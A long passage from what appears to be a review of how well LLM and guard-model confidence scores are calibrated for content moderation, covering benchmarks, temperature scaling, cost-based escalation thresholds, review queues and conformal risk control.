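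Hu used Safety-Flag to measure error rates, calibration and the ranking of errors on the same roughly 1,400 items. The benchmark takes 198 to 200 items from each of seven datasets, and about half of the items are harmful. ToxiGen has statements about minority groups, ToxiChat has conversations based on Reddit, and Ethics has descriptions of moral and immoral actions. The other four, XSTest, BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis, contain requests to chatbots, some with the chatbot's answer. Much of the benchmark is therefore unlike social media content.

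Each model chose between option A, to flag the item, and option B, not to flag it. Hu used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence, and also asked the model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10. This table uses the probability. Its last three columns give the model's error rate on the remaining items after reviewers take none, the least confident 20%, or the least confident half.

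| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling | No review | 20% reviewed | 50% reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 19% | 9% | 0.125 | 0.038 | 13.6% | 7.3% | 4.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27% | 8% | 0.169 | 0.037 | 17.3% | 12.6% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15% | 26% | 0.194 | 0.051 | 20.5% | 13.7% | 8.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 40% | 10% | 0.198 | 0.035 | 25.5% | 20.9% | 12.0% |
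| OLMo 2 7B | 10% | 54% | 0.125 | 0.048 | 32.2% | 29.0% | 24.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 8% | 0.368 | 0.118 | 46.4% | 43.3% | 33.2% |

Hu found that all six models were overconfident, with an average confidence of 94% and an average accuracy of 74%. Hu fitted each model's temperature on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. The best temperatures ranged from 2.7 for OLMo to 9.0 for Llama, and temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

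A low ECE doesn't mean that a model's confidence will help reviewers find its errors. Before scaling, OLMo was as well calibrated as the best model in the table, but the less confident half of its decisions, which went to reviewers, contained only about 62% of its errors, compared with 50% for a random half. The figure was 76% for Gemma and 84% for Qwen2.5 32B. Selecting decisions by confidence found more errors than random selection for every model, but Llama was still wrong on a third of the items left unreviewed.

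A single ECE can also hide a large difference between harmful and acceptable content. Llama's ECE was 0.03 on harmful items and 0.73 on acceptable ones, because it flagged nearly everything with high confidence. A review band would therefore have missed most of its false alarms. OLMo had the opposite problem, with an ECE of 0.31 on harmful items and 0.06 on acceptable ones. Temperature scaling with a single temperature lowers confidence in both verdicts by the same rule, so it cannot correct a model that is overconfident mainly when it flags.

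Hu also checked whether review helped only because the least confident items came from the hardest datasets. Choosing the least confident half within each dataset gave similar results for most models, so low confidence was a sign of error even among similar items. For OLMo, this method reduced the remaining error rate from 24.7% to 19.3%. A platform using a model like OLMo might do better with a separate confidence threshold for each kind of content.

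These results depend partly on the prompt. Hu repeated the test on three of the datasets with four of the models, swapping the letters so that A meant "do not flag". Llama's false-alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On Ethics, OLMo missed 80% of the harmful items before the swap and 2% after it, while its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%. The swap changed which kind of error was more common in four of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, while rewording the instruction did so in only one. The finding that Llama flags 85% of acceptable content therefore applies to one particular prompt, and a platform would have to measure its model again after changing its prompt.

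The benchmark has other limits. Its items are in English, and half of them are harmful, a far larger share than on a real platform. Each item has a single label, so the results cannot show whether confidence falls on posts that people disagree about. Each dataset has only about 200 items, which makes the results for any single dataset imprecise. Most of the models are small and several years behind the best available.

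### Guard models

Hu ran four guard models on every dataset except Ethics, which they are not designed to judge. The last column is the area under the risk–coverage curve.

| Model | False alarms | Misses | ECE | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the six general models | 33% | 18% | 0.205 | 0.140 |
| WildGuard 7B | 13% | 11% | 0.092 | 0.069 |
| Aegis 7B | 19% | 17% | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 5% | 35% | 0.155 | 0.094 |
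| ShieldGemma 9B | 4% | 50% | 0.178 | 0.174 |

The guard models made fewer false alarms and were better calibrated than the average general model. Part of this difference comes from Llama 3.1, since the general models' average false-alarm rate falls to about 23% without it. WildGuard and Aegis also benefited from training data that overlapped with the datasets of the same names. ShieldGemma, whose own policy covers only four types of harm, missed half the harmful items, and its confidence was a poorer guide to its errors than the average general model's. A guard model can pass harmful content with high confidence when its policy doesn't cover that type of harm.

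Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) found worse calibration in a larger study, *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, which tested nine guard models on 12 datasets of user requests and chatbot answers. Average ECE on requests ranged from 0.144 for WildGuard to 0.285 for the first Llama Guard. Several models made most of their predictions with confidence above 90%. ECE also varied widely between datasets. The first Llama Guard had an ECE of 0.090 on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 0.681 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

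One reason may be that a single word can strongly affect a guard model's score. When Liu and colleagues gave Llama Guard only a space, it put the probability of "safe" at 75.5%. When they gave it only the word "unsafe", which is harmless on its own, the probability fell to 18.2%.

Temperature scaling helped much less in this study than in Hu's. Hu fitted and tested each temperature on the same mixture of datasets, whereas Liu and colleagues fitted each one on XSTest and then applied it to every dataset. Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, but its average over all seven sets of requests fell only from 0.285 to 0.263. For MD-Judge, a model that checks chatbot answers, average ECE rose from 0.114 to 0.145. The difference between the two studies suggests that a platform should fit the temperature on its own labelled posts and check it again when the content changes.

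Liu and colleagues also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labelled posts. It divides the probability of each label by the probability that the model gives that label for an empty input, which corrects for any lean towards "safe" that is present without a post to read. Unlike temperature scaling, this can change both the verdicts and how posts rank by confidence. It improved average calibration on requests for most of the models, but WildGuard's ECE rose from 0.144 to 0.241.

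A confidence threshold can have the same problem as a temperature when a platform applies it to new content. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a small guard model trained with an added penalty for poor calibration. With a threshold tuned on development data, the model automated decisions on 73% to 78% of the items in three unfamiliar datasets. A version without the penalty automated far fewer, so the same approach would have sent many more items to human review. The result comes from the model's own developers, but it shows that review workload can change sharply even when the threshold stays the same.

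How well a model's confidence separates its errors from its correct decisions also varies with the content. Bachar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, here the chance that a random correct decision has higher confidence than a random wrong one. When confidence was the probability the model gave its answer, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had an AUROC of 0.86 on English texts and 0.67 on short videos in 12 languages, while GPT-4o's fell only from 0.90 to 0.85. A platform that tested the Gemini model only on text would expect human review of low-confidence videos to catch far more errors than it would.

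Among newer guard models too, the better-calibrated model is not always better at ranking harmful items above harmless ones. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" each explain the text. Its average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.088, compared with 0.138 for Qwen3Guard, and it made fewer errors with a confidence above 90%. But Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking. A platform would have to plot both models' risk–coverage curves to see which one would let it use its reviewers better.

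### Token probabilities and self-reported confidence

The studies above mostly take confidence from token probabilities, the probabilities a language model gives to the words or letters it could answer with. Testers can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In Safety-Flag, the stated numbers were better calibrated for all six general models but worse at ranking errors. For Gemma, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.105, compared with 0.168 for token probabilities, but its area under the risk–coverage curve was 0.097, compared with 0.082 (lower is better for both). A scale from 1 to 10 produces many ties, so a reviewer who can check only some of the items rated 9 cannot use the rating to choose among them. Hu also sampled five answers per item and used their agreement as the confidence measure, but this was worse still for most models.

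Stated confidence is a particular problem for automatic removal, where a platform may want very few false alarms. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, measured how much unsafe text a model could catch while flagging no more than 1% of safe text. They also compared answers given directly with answers given after written reasoning. These are the average recalls for QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, on nine safety datasets:

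| Source of the score | Direct answer | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

When testers used stated confidence with direct answers, they caught no unsafe text on five of the nine datasets. The two kinds of score usually ranked items in a similar order, but the stated numbers were too coarse for testers to set a strict enough threshold.

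Reasoning generally raised accuracy in this study, but it also pushed token probabilities towards 0 or 1. In one example, the probability the model assigned to a harmless request being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% as it reasoned. Errors like this have the same confidence as correct decisions, so no confidence threshold can separate them. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90% certain raised its recall on one dataset from 21.5% to 40.1%, though direct answers remained better overall.

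Other studies have found the same effect. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), 99.8% of a reasoning guard model's scores were at 0 or 1, leaving almost no room to set a threshold. A guard model that gave only a label had an expected calibration error of 0.043, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.015. Bachar and colleagues also found that asking for reasoning inflated confidence and made calibration worse. A platform that wants the higher accuracy of reasoning could run the model with and without it, and use the probability from the direct answer to decide which posts to escalate. It should first test whether that probability predicts errors in the reasoned verdict.

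Some companies do not give customers their models' token probabilities. Hu could not obtain them for GPT-5.4 mini, a reasoning model that missed 19% of harmful items, and so could not use them to calculate its ECE or risk–coverage curve. A platform without access to token probabilities has to rely on the model's stated confidence or find another signal.

### Newer models

No one appears to have run a test like Safety-Flag on the strongest current models, but studies of other tasks suggest that overconfidence persists. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPT-6 models were more overconfident than models such as Jev when judging whether text contained made-up information. Among the Jev-like models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, and the model explained 15%. If moderation is similar, good calibration on a public dataset is weak evidence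 that the model will be well calibrated on a platform's own posts.

Models can still differ widely in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), which does not test moderation, reports an expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of 0.067 for GPT-5, 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) tested whether models could predict their own refusals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 85.4% of its predictions the highest confidence rating, and 98.3% of those were right. GPT-5.2 gave the highest rating to 80% of its wrong predictions.

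The most recent evidence on moderation is from *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026), which ran four current models from Chinese developers on HateCheck in September 2026 and asked each to state its confidence between 0 and 1. All four had a balanced accuracy above 0.95, but their confidence differed in how well it separated correct decisions from errors. The AUROC for this separation was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash, 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash and 0.778 for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. MiniMax stated a confidence of at least 0.9 on 84% of its errors, so sending every decision below 0.9 to a human would catch at most 16% of them. HateCheck consists of short, clear cases, so these results may not carry over to borderline posts.

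Confidence also failed to reveal that the models missed hate against some groups more often than others. Another of the models, Hy4 Preview, flagged "I really can't stand trans people like you" but passed the same sentence about women, calling it personal dislike. Across sentences that differed only in the group named, its miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than the average for the other six groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which names sex as a protected characteristic, did not close the gap. Wang and Song found that average confidence on errors did not differ systematically between groups. A review band would therefore not pick out the extra misses about women, and a platform would need matched sentences like these to find them.

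## Setting escalation thresholds from costs and review capacity

A calibrated score is the probability that a post violates the policy. To choose an action based on that score, a platform also needs the costs of leaving up a violating post, removing an acceptable one, and reviewing a post. Simple algebra then gives the thresholds. Agreeing on the costs is harder, and so is deciding what to do when the calculation selects more posts than reviewers can read.

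### The cheapest of three actions

Let p be the probability that a post violates the policy. A miss costs C_fn, a false alarm costs C_fp and a human review costs C_h. The expected cost of each action is:

- C_fn × p for leaving the post up;
- C_fp × (1 − p) for removing it;
- C_h for escalating it.

The platform takes the action with the lowest penalty. In an analysis of Civil Comments, Yadav sets the penalty at 5 for a miss (C_fn), 1 for a false alarm (C_fp) and 0.5 for a human review (C_h).

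| p | Leave | Remove | Escalate | Cheapest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | Leave |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.30 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | Escalate |
| 0.62 | 3.10 | 0.38 | 0.50 | Remove |

A review costs the same as leaving a post up when p = C_h / C_fn = 0.1, and the same as removing it when p = 1 − C_h / C_fp = 0.5. The platform therefore leaves a post up when p is below 0.1, escalates it when p is between 0.1 and 0.5, and removes it when p is above 0.5.

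Without reviewers, the platform would need a single threshold at p = C_fp / (C_fn + C_fp) = 1/6, where leaving content up and removing it have the same expected cost, 5/6. At any other p, the better action has a lower expected cost, so if a review costs 5/6 or more, escalation never reduces the expected cost and the review band disappears.

Under these costs, the football reply from the first section, which scored 0.62, is removed automatically, whereas thresholds of 0.30 and 0.90 sent it to a reviewer. Those thresholds would be justified if a miss cost C_h / 0.30, or about 3.3 reviews, and a false alarm cost C_h / 0.10, or 10 reviews. A platform that uses them is treating a wrongful removal as three times as bad as a miss, whether or not anyone there chose that ratio.

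The rule works only with calibrated probabilities. When the model Yadav tested gave ordinary comments a score of 0.97, only 49% of raters on average had called them toxic. If that fraction is treated as the probability of a violation, as in Yadav's analysis, these comments belong just inside the review band. A platform that applied the thresholds to the raw scores would remove them all without review.

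### Severe threats and minor insults

A platform can set different costs for different rules. In this table a review always costs 0.5, and all the costs except Yadav's are invented.

| Kind of post | C_fn | C_fp | Leave below | Remove above | Single threshold without review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat of violence | 50 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Threat, where removal also closes the account | 50 | 5 | 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
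| Yadav's costs | 5 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| Minor insult | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The lower threshold depends only on the costs of a miss and a review, and the upper one only on the costs of a false alarm and a review. A more severe harm therefore reduces the lower threshold, so people check posts the system would otherwise have left up, but it doesn't justify removing posts at a lower score as long as reviewers are available. A harsher penalty for the author raises the upper threshold. For the minor insult, the two thresholds meet and the review band between them disappears, because even the most doubtful automatic decision costs no more than a review.

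Extending the band downwards can add many reviews because most posts have low scores. Suppose that out of 10,000 posts, 300 have a probability between 0.10 and 0.50 of being a threat, and another 1,100 have a probability between 0.01 and 0.10. Lowering the threshold from 0.10 to 0.01 raises the number of reviews from 300 to 1,400. If the added posts have an average probability of 0.03, reviewers will read about 33 of them for each threat they find. The extra reviews are still worthwhile at these costs, since one missed threat costs as much as 100 reviews.

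Separate bands require a separate probability for each rule, so a general toxicity score is not enough. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not reliably distinguish one criterion from another, and such models would put posts in the wrong band.

### Whose costs count

The obvious objection to the rule is that nobody can measure C_fn and C_fp, because people disagree about how to weigh harm to the target of abuse against harm to an author whose acceptable post is removed. Yadav concedes that setting them is a contested value judgment, and reports results for a range of settings, with a miss weighted 2 to 10 times as heavily as a false alarm.

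In *How do you feel?* (Lammerts, Lippmann and colleagues, 2023), social media users objected more when a fictional platform moderated a harmless post than when it missed a hateful one, so even the assumption that a miss is worse than a false alarm is open to dispute. The study surveyed 160 users about the platform's decisions on 40 tweets, half of them hateful. Half of the participants could answer with any number they liked, giving one twice as large if they agreed or disagreed twice as strongly. The researchers could therefore calculate ratios between the answers, which an ordinary agreement scale does not allow.

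If Yadav's two error costs are swapped, so that C_fn is 1 and C_fp is 5, the platform leaves up posts scoring below 0.5, escalates those from 0.5 to 0.9 and removes those above 0.9. The original escalation band ran from 0.1 to 0.5, so a platform with the swapped costs would send entirely different posts to its reviewers.

The survey is weak evidence for any particular ratio because its participants were paid online workers judging a small set of tweets, and people targeted by hate speech might have answered differently. Lammerts and colleagues also point out that costs depend on whose perspective is used. Escalation takes up reviewers' time, which matters to the business, but users are affected because a possibly hateful post stays visible while it waits for review. A company that counts only its own expenses will assign a low cost to misses, because other people bear most of the harm.

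The calculation is still worth doing, because a platform that picks its thresholds by instinct is also choosing a ratio between the costs of the two errors. Writing the costs down lets other people see that choice and argue with it. A platform can also calculate its bands under several plausible sets of costs. If a post falls in the review band under all of them, it goes to a reviewer regardless of the disagreement about values.

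### When reviewers can read only a fixed share

The cost rule assumes that a platform can buy as many reviews as it wants. In practice, hiring and training reviewers takes time, so the platform has to get the most out of those it has. Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, studied this problem at Jigsaw and Google Research. They define review efficiency as the share of reviewed posts that the model had got wrong. If reviewers correct every error they see, then

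combined accuracy = model accuracy + review share × review efficiency.

The final decision is right if the model was right or a reviewer corrected its error. Suppose a model is right on 92% of 10,000 comments. Reviewers read 500 of them (5%) and correct the 200 that the model got wrong. Review efficiency is then 40%, and combined accuracy rises to 92% + 0.05 × 40%, or 94%. If they had read a random 5%, review efficiency would have been 8% and combined accuracy 92.4%.

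The researchers trained their models on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, written between 2004 and 2015. They tested them on other Wikipedia comments and then on about a million comments from some 50 English-language news sites, taken from Civil Comments. The second test imitates a platform using a model on content unlike its training data. All the models were versions of BERT, a small language model from 2018, and differed in how they estimated uncertainty. One version, for example, averaged the scores of ten separately trained copies. These models are now outdated, but the formula holds for any model.

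For the basic version, AUROC fell from about 0.97 on Wikipedia to about 0.78 on the news comments. Accuracy rose from 92.3% to 96.3%, because toxic comments were rarer on the news sites. Kivlichan and colleagues counted 2.5% of the news comments as toxic, compared with 9.6% on Wikipedia. (The usual cut-off for Civil Comments gives about 8%, so they probably used a stricter one.)

The researchers compared two ways to choose comments for review. Review by uncertainty starts with the scores closest to 0.5, and review by toxicity starts with the highest scores. For review shares from 0.1% to 20%, they calculated a combined AUROC, which includes the reviewers' corrections. Review by uncertainty had the higher combined AUROC at every share on both sets of comments. On Wikipedia, switching to it helped more than any change of model. The gain in combined AUROC was only about 0.01, but the researchers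 reported a gain in review efficiency of more than 30 percentage points.

That efficiency advantage did not last as reviewers read more. On Wikipedia, review by toxicity found more errors once reviewers were reading somewhere between 10% and 15% of comments. On the news comments, this happened at about 2%, except with models trained with an objective that gives more weight to difficult examples, for which the two methods ended up about equally efficient.

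Kivlichan and colleagues attribute the crossover to the models making more false alarms than misses. This invented example has 1,000 comments and a model that flags scores of 0.5 or more:

| Score | Comments | Model errors |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 40 | 4 |
| Below 0.1 | 900 | 2 |

With time for 20 comments, reviewers find 4 errors if they start with the highest toxicity scores and 10 if they start with the most uncertain scores, those nearest 0.5. With time for 60, they find 26 errors if they start with the highest scores and about 21 if they start near 0.5. By then, reviewers who started with the highest scores have checked every flagged comment and corrected every false alarm, while those who started near 0.5 have spent much of their time on comments scored between 0.1 and 0.4, where errors are rare.

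Finding more errors does not necessarily prevent more harm. Most of the 26 errors are false alarms, while the errors at scores between 0.1 and 0.4 are all misses. If half the errors in the middle group are misses, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm and a miss as five, then 60 reviews chosen by toxicity prevent 46 units and 60 chosen by uncertainty prevent about 51. Combined accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, so a platform that considers one kind more harmful should not use it alone to choose between the two methods.

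### Fitting the cost rule to a fixed capacity

The cost rule leads to a different order. A review saves the expected cost of the automatic action, known as decision risk, minus the cost of the review. Under Yadav's costs, a post with a probability of 1/6 has a decision risk of 0.83, so a review saves 0.33. A post with a probability of 0.5 has a decision risk of 0.5, so a review saves nothing, even though the model is least certain at that point. If reviewers don't have time for the whole band, they should start at 1/6 and work outwards.

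The platform can match the number of escalated posts to its review capacity by raising C_h in the formulas. Raising C_h from 0.5 to 0.7, for example, narrows the escalation band from 0.10–0.50 to 0.14–0.30. The higher figure includes the value of the other posts a reviewer could have read in the same time.

Some platforms may not want to remove posts without a person's approval. Leaving a post up is then the only automatic action, and its expected cost, C_fn × p, rises steadily with the score. Reviewers should therefore start with the highest-scoring posts, as in review by toxicity.

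Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, simulated a system of this kind. Trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets for the study, all from a single day in September 2022, before Twitter changed owners. About 0.29% were hateful, and 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months later. No model could remove hate automatically without either missing much of it or taking down many acceptable tweets, but about half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% that models scored highest. Reviewers who read that 3.2% would therefore find about one hateful tweet in every 22.

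In the simulation, reviewers started with tweets that combined a high score with a lot of early engagement. With as many moderators as Twitter had reported, they prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across six languages. Moderators made a meaningful difference in English, French and German, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Tonneau and colleagues assumed a slower review process than platforms probably use, so the real moderators might have prevented more.

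Tonneau and colleagues also estimated what more reviewers would cost. Preventing 80% of the engagement with hateful tweets would take about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and 7.9% for all eight languages in the study. The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of revenue. Review capacity is therefore partly the platform's choice, and choosing a low capacity implies that it assigns a low cost to misses. They argue that regulators should use fines to make platforms bear more of the harm, which would raise C_fn in the cost rule.

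### Queues and delay

A queue can grow very long before reviewers run out of hours. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes Facebook's simulator for its review queues. In one example, reviewers at a site in Texas had 1,660 hours available. When their workload rose from 1,601 to 1,653 hours, the average time from a post's arrival to a decision rose from 189 seconds to 1,343 (about 22 minutes). A 3% increase in work made posts wait seven times as long because reviewers had hardly any spare time to absorb a busy period. These figures come from simulated data and show the pattern rather than Facebook's actual delays.

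Delay changes the cost rule because a wrong automatic decision does harm until someone corrects it. Suppose that the system takes the cheaper automatic action while a post waits, and that a share d of the harm from a wrong decision occurs before the review. Escalation is then worthwhile only if

decision risk > C_h / (1 − d).

A delay therefore has the same effect as a higher review cost. If 20% of the harm occurs before the review, Yadav's C_h rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and the band shrinks from 0.10–0.50 to 0.125–0.375. At 40%, C_h rises to 5/6 and the band vanishes. A next-day review is nearly worthless for a post that gets most of its views in the first hour.

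*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024), an earlier version of *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems*, gives two reasons why fixed thresholds waste reviewers' time. First, the number of posts and reviewers changes during the day, so the same thresholds can produce a long queue at one hour and leave reviewers idle at another. Second, posts with the same average harm can differ in how unpredictable they are. A review rarely changes the decision when nearly all posts of a type are slightly harmful, but it is worth more when a type looks harmless on average and includes a few very harmful posts.

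Their alternative compares the harm a review would prevent with the length of the queue. For each type of post, the system estimates the expected loss per period from the better automatic action, then multiplies it by the number of periods in which people will see the post. It escalates the post if this total, multiplied by a weighting factor, is at least as large as the number of similar posts already waiting.

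Lykouris and Weng tested this in a simulation with two types of post, each visible for up to 500 periods. Harm varied equally within each type, but one type was close to the line between harmful and harmless, while the other was harmless on average. With a weighting factor of 0.03, the system would escalate a borderline post if no more than five posts of that type were waiting, and a probably harmless post if no more than one of its type was waiting. The band of posts sent for review therefore widens when the queue is short and narrows when it is long.

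In the simulation, capacity dropped from nine reviewers to two for a fifth of the time. The queue-based rule did almost as well as an ideal benchmark with no queueing delay. Five other methods did much worse, including using no reviewers, sending everything to review, and adjusting to the planned number of reviewers without checking the queue. But the simulated system had exact values for the average harm of each type of post and for how long people would view each post, which a real platform can only estimate.

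A system that learns these averages from reviewers' decisions can fail to learn some of them. In another simulation, 95% of one type of post was harmful, but the system never learned this because another type always had the longer queue and took all the reviewers' time. Lykouris and Weng fixed this by giving priority to a few posts whose labels would be most informative. A platform that reviews only posts inside its band has a similar problem, since it gets no labels for posts outside it.

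### What conformal risk control guarantees

Instead of estimating costs, a platform could start with a limit, such as missing no more than 5% of violating posts. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, provide a way to choose a threshold that respects such a limit without assuming that the model's scores are calibrated. The method needs a set of n labelled cases, a loss that is never greater than B, and a setting that makes the system more cautious. It picks the least cautious setting for which

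n/(n + 1) × average loss + B/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the limit. The second term is a safety margin that shrinks as the number of cases grows.

For misses, the cases are violating posts, and the loss is 1 if the system would leave the post up without review and 0 otherwise. If k of the n posts fall below the lower threshold, the condition becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With a limit of 5%, at most 9 of 199 violating posts may fall below the threshold, and none may if there are only 19. With fewer than 19, no threshold meets the limit, so the platform would have to review every post it leaves up.

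The guarantee is that the expected loss on a new case is no more than α. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a later textbook, explains that this is an average over both the new case and the random choice of labelled cases. An unlucky sample of labelled cases can therefore produce a threshold with an expected loss above α. In an experiment on medical images, with 1,000 labelled images and a 10% limit on the miss rate, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits must have gone over 10%.

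An average miss rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 95% of violating posts are in English and 5% are in Hindi, a system that misses 3% of the English ones and 43% of the Hindi ones has an overall miss rate of 5%. The platform can set a separate threshold for each language, but it then needs enough labelled violations in each. The guarantee also doesn't limit the number of reviews. A platform can set either its miss rate or its review workload, but the one it sets determines the other.

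The original method works only if more caution never increases the loss. Misses meet this condition, because lowering the score below which the platform leaves posts up cannot create a new miss. Total cost can rise with more caution, since each extra review adds an expense as well as preventing some errors. Selective risk can also rise, if the platform escalates more correct decisions than wrong ones. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to losses like these if the procedure for choosing the threshold is stable, meaning roughly that adding a case to the data changes the result very little.

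The most demanding assumption is that new posts resemble the labelled ones. Formally, the cases must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information and a new post could just as well have been one of the labelled posts. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that real data may violate this assumption. An election, a new slang term or a policy change could suddenly make new posts differ from the labelled ones. Taking labelled posts only from the review queue could also violate the assumption, because they would differ from the posts that the system left up.

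Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guaranteed limit gets looser as the new data differ more from the old. If only the mix of posts has changed, and similar posts still deserve the same labels, the platform can correct for this by giving more weight to labelled posts of the kinds that have become more common. Otherwise it needs new labels. AUROC was lower on the news sites than on Wikipedia, so a guarantee made for one platform may not hold on another.

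### If reviewers make mistakes

Kivlichan and colleagues assume that reviewers are always right, as do Lykouris and Weng. The cost rule makes the same assumption by giving escalation a fixed cost. Yadav defends the assumption by treating a review as an authoritative decision under the policy, which need not reveal an objective truth. That is reasonable for posts with no clear answer, but reviewers can be wrong about other posts.

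Allowing for their errors changes Kivlichan and colleagues' formula to

combined accuracy = model accuracy + review share × (review efficiency − reviewers' error rate),

where the error rate covers the posts that reviewers actually see. In the earlier example, with an efficiency of 40%, reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time raise accuracy from 92% to 93.5%, instead of 94%. If they were wrong on more than 40% of the escalated posts, review would lower accuracy.

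The effect on the review band is larger. If reviewers are wrong 10% of the time on violating and acceptable posts alike, Yadav's band shrinks from 0.10–0.50 to about 0.13–0.29. At a 20% error rate, the band disappears. A platform has to measure reviewers' error rate inside the band before it can tell how wide the band should be. Their average accuracy across all their work would be a poor guide, because escalation gives them the harder posts.

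## Which signal should choose the cases for human review

A platform may escalate a post because the automatic decision is likely to be a serious mistake, or because informed people disagree about the post. These two reasons can lead it to escalate different posts. When informed people disagree, any decision favours some values over others, and the platform may want a person to make that choice even when a review costs more than it saves.

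The table shows the difference for four comments with ten raters each. It uses Yadav's costs of 5 for a miss, 1 for a false alarm and 0.5 for a review, and the share of "toxic" votes as the probability of a violation.

| "Toxic" votes out of 10 | Human disagreement | Cheaper automatic action | Decision risk | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.47 | Leave | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.72 | Remove | 0.8 | 0.3 |
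| 5 | 1 | Remove | 0.5 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.72 | Remove | 0.2 | −0.3 |

Reviewing the comment with 2 votes saves the most. The comment with 8 votes divided raters just as much, but reviewing it costs more than it saves. A platform that wants people to decide contested posts would review the comment with 5 votes first, although that saves nothing.

The aims conflict because a miss and a false alarm are not equally harmful. If they were, decision risk would also peak at 5 votes. When a miss is five times as harmful as a false alarm, decision risk peaks at a rater fraction of 0.17, and when it is ten times as harmful, at 0.09.

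### Two signals from one model

Yadav tested whether one model could serve both aims, using an unnamed commercial product that returns probabilities instead of text. Yadav sent it 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, each with ten yes-or-no questions. The main question was whether the comment was toxic by the dataset's definition. Six more covered severe toxicity, obscenity, threats, insults, identity attacks and sexual content, which the dataset's raters had also marked. The other three covered sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person. All ten answers cost $0.000025 per comment.

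Yadav calculated two signals from the answers. One is the model's own uncertainty about the main question. If p is the probability it gives for "toxic", this is

1 − |2p − 1|,

which is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. The other signal is the spread across sub-questions, which is the average binary entropy of the six answers about types of toxicity. It is high when several of those answers are close to 0.5. In an invented example, a model gives a comment 0.96 for toxicity, so its uncertainty is only 0.08. Its six other answers are 0.05, 0.3, 0.02, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.02, which give a spread of 0.57.

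The next table compares the signals on both aims. AUROC measures how well each signal finds the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. The cost is an average over all levels of coverage, and lower is better.

| How comments are chosen for review | AUROC for disagreement | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own uncertainty | 0.46 | 0.504 |
| Spread across sub-questions | 0.75 | 0.542 |
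| At random | 0.50 | 0.546 |
| With perfect knowledge of the votes | – | 0.417 |

The model's uncertainty did not help find contested comments. For example, it gave a probability of 0.96 to "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain", which 59% of raters called toxic. Its answers hardly changed when Yadav repeated the questions, so random variation does not explain the result.

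The order reversed for cost, with the model's uncertainty the better signal and spread barely better than choosing cases at random. Using uncertainty achieved only about a third of the saving that perfect knowledge would allow, though Yadav describes this result as close to the best possible.

Yadav calculated both human disagreement and decision risk from the same rater fraction, so the test could not include a post that divides ordinary readers but clearly breaks a written rule. On a platform with a detailed policy, the posts people dispute and the posts the model gets wrong could overlap even less.

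### Why the model's uncertainty reduced costs

The model's uncertainty did well on the cost measure largely by accident. The model overestimates toxicity: when it scored comments at 0.5, only about 24% of raters had called them toxic. Choosing the comments scored nearest 0.5 therefore selected ones that close to 17% of raters had called toxic, which is where decision risk is highest.

To confirm this, Yadav recalibrated the scores with isotonic regression, which maps each score to the share of raters who called similarly scored comments toxic and never reverses the order of two scores. Unlike temperature scaling, this method can move a score across 0.5, so it changes which comments count as uncertain.

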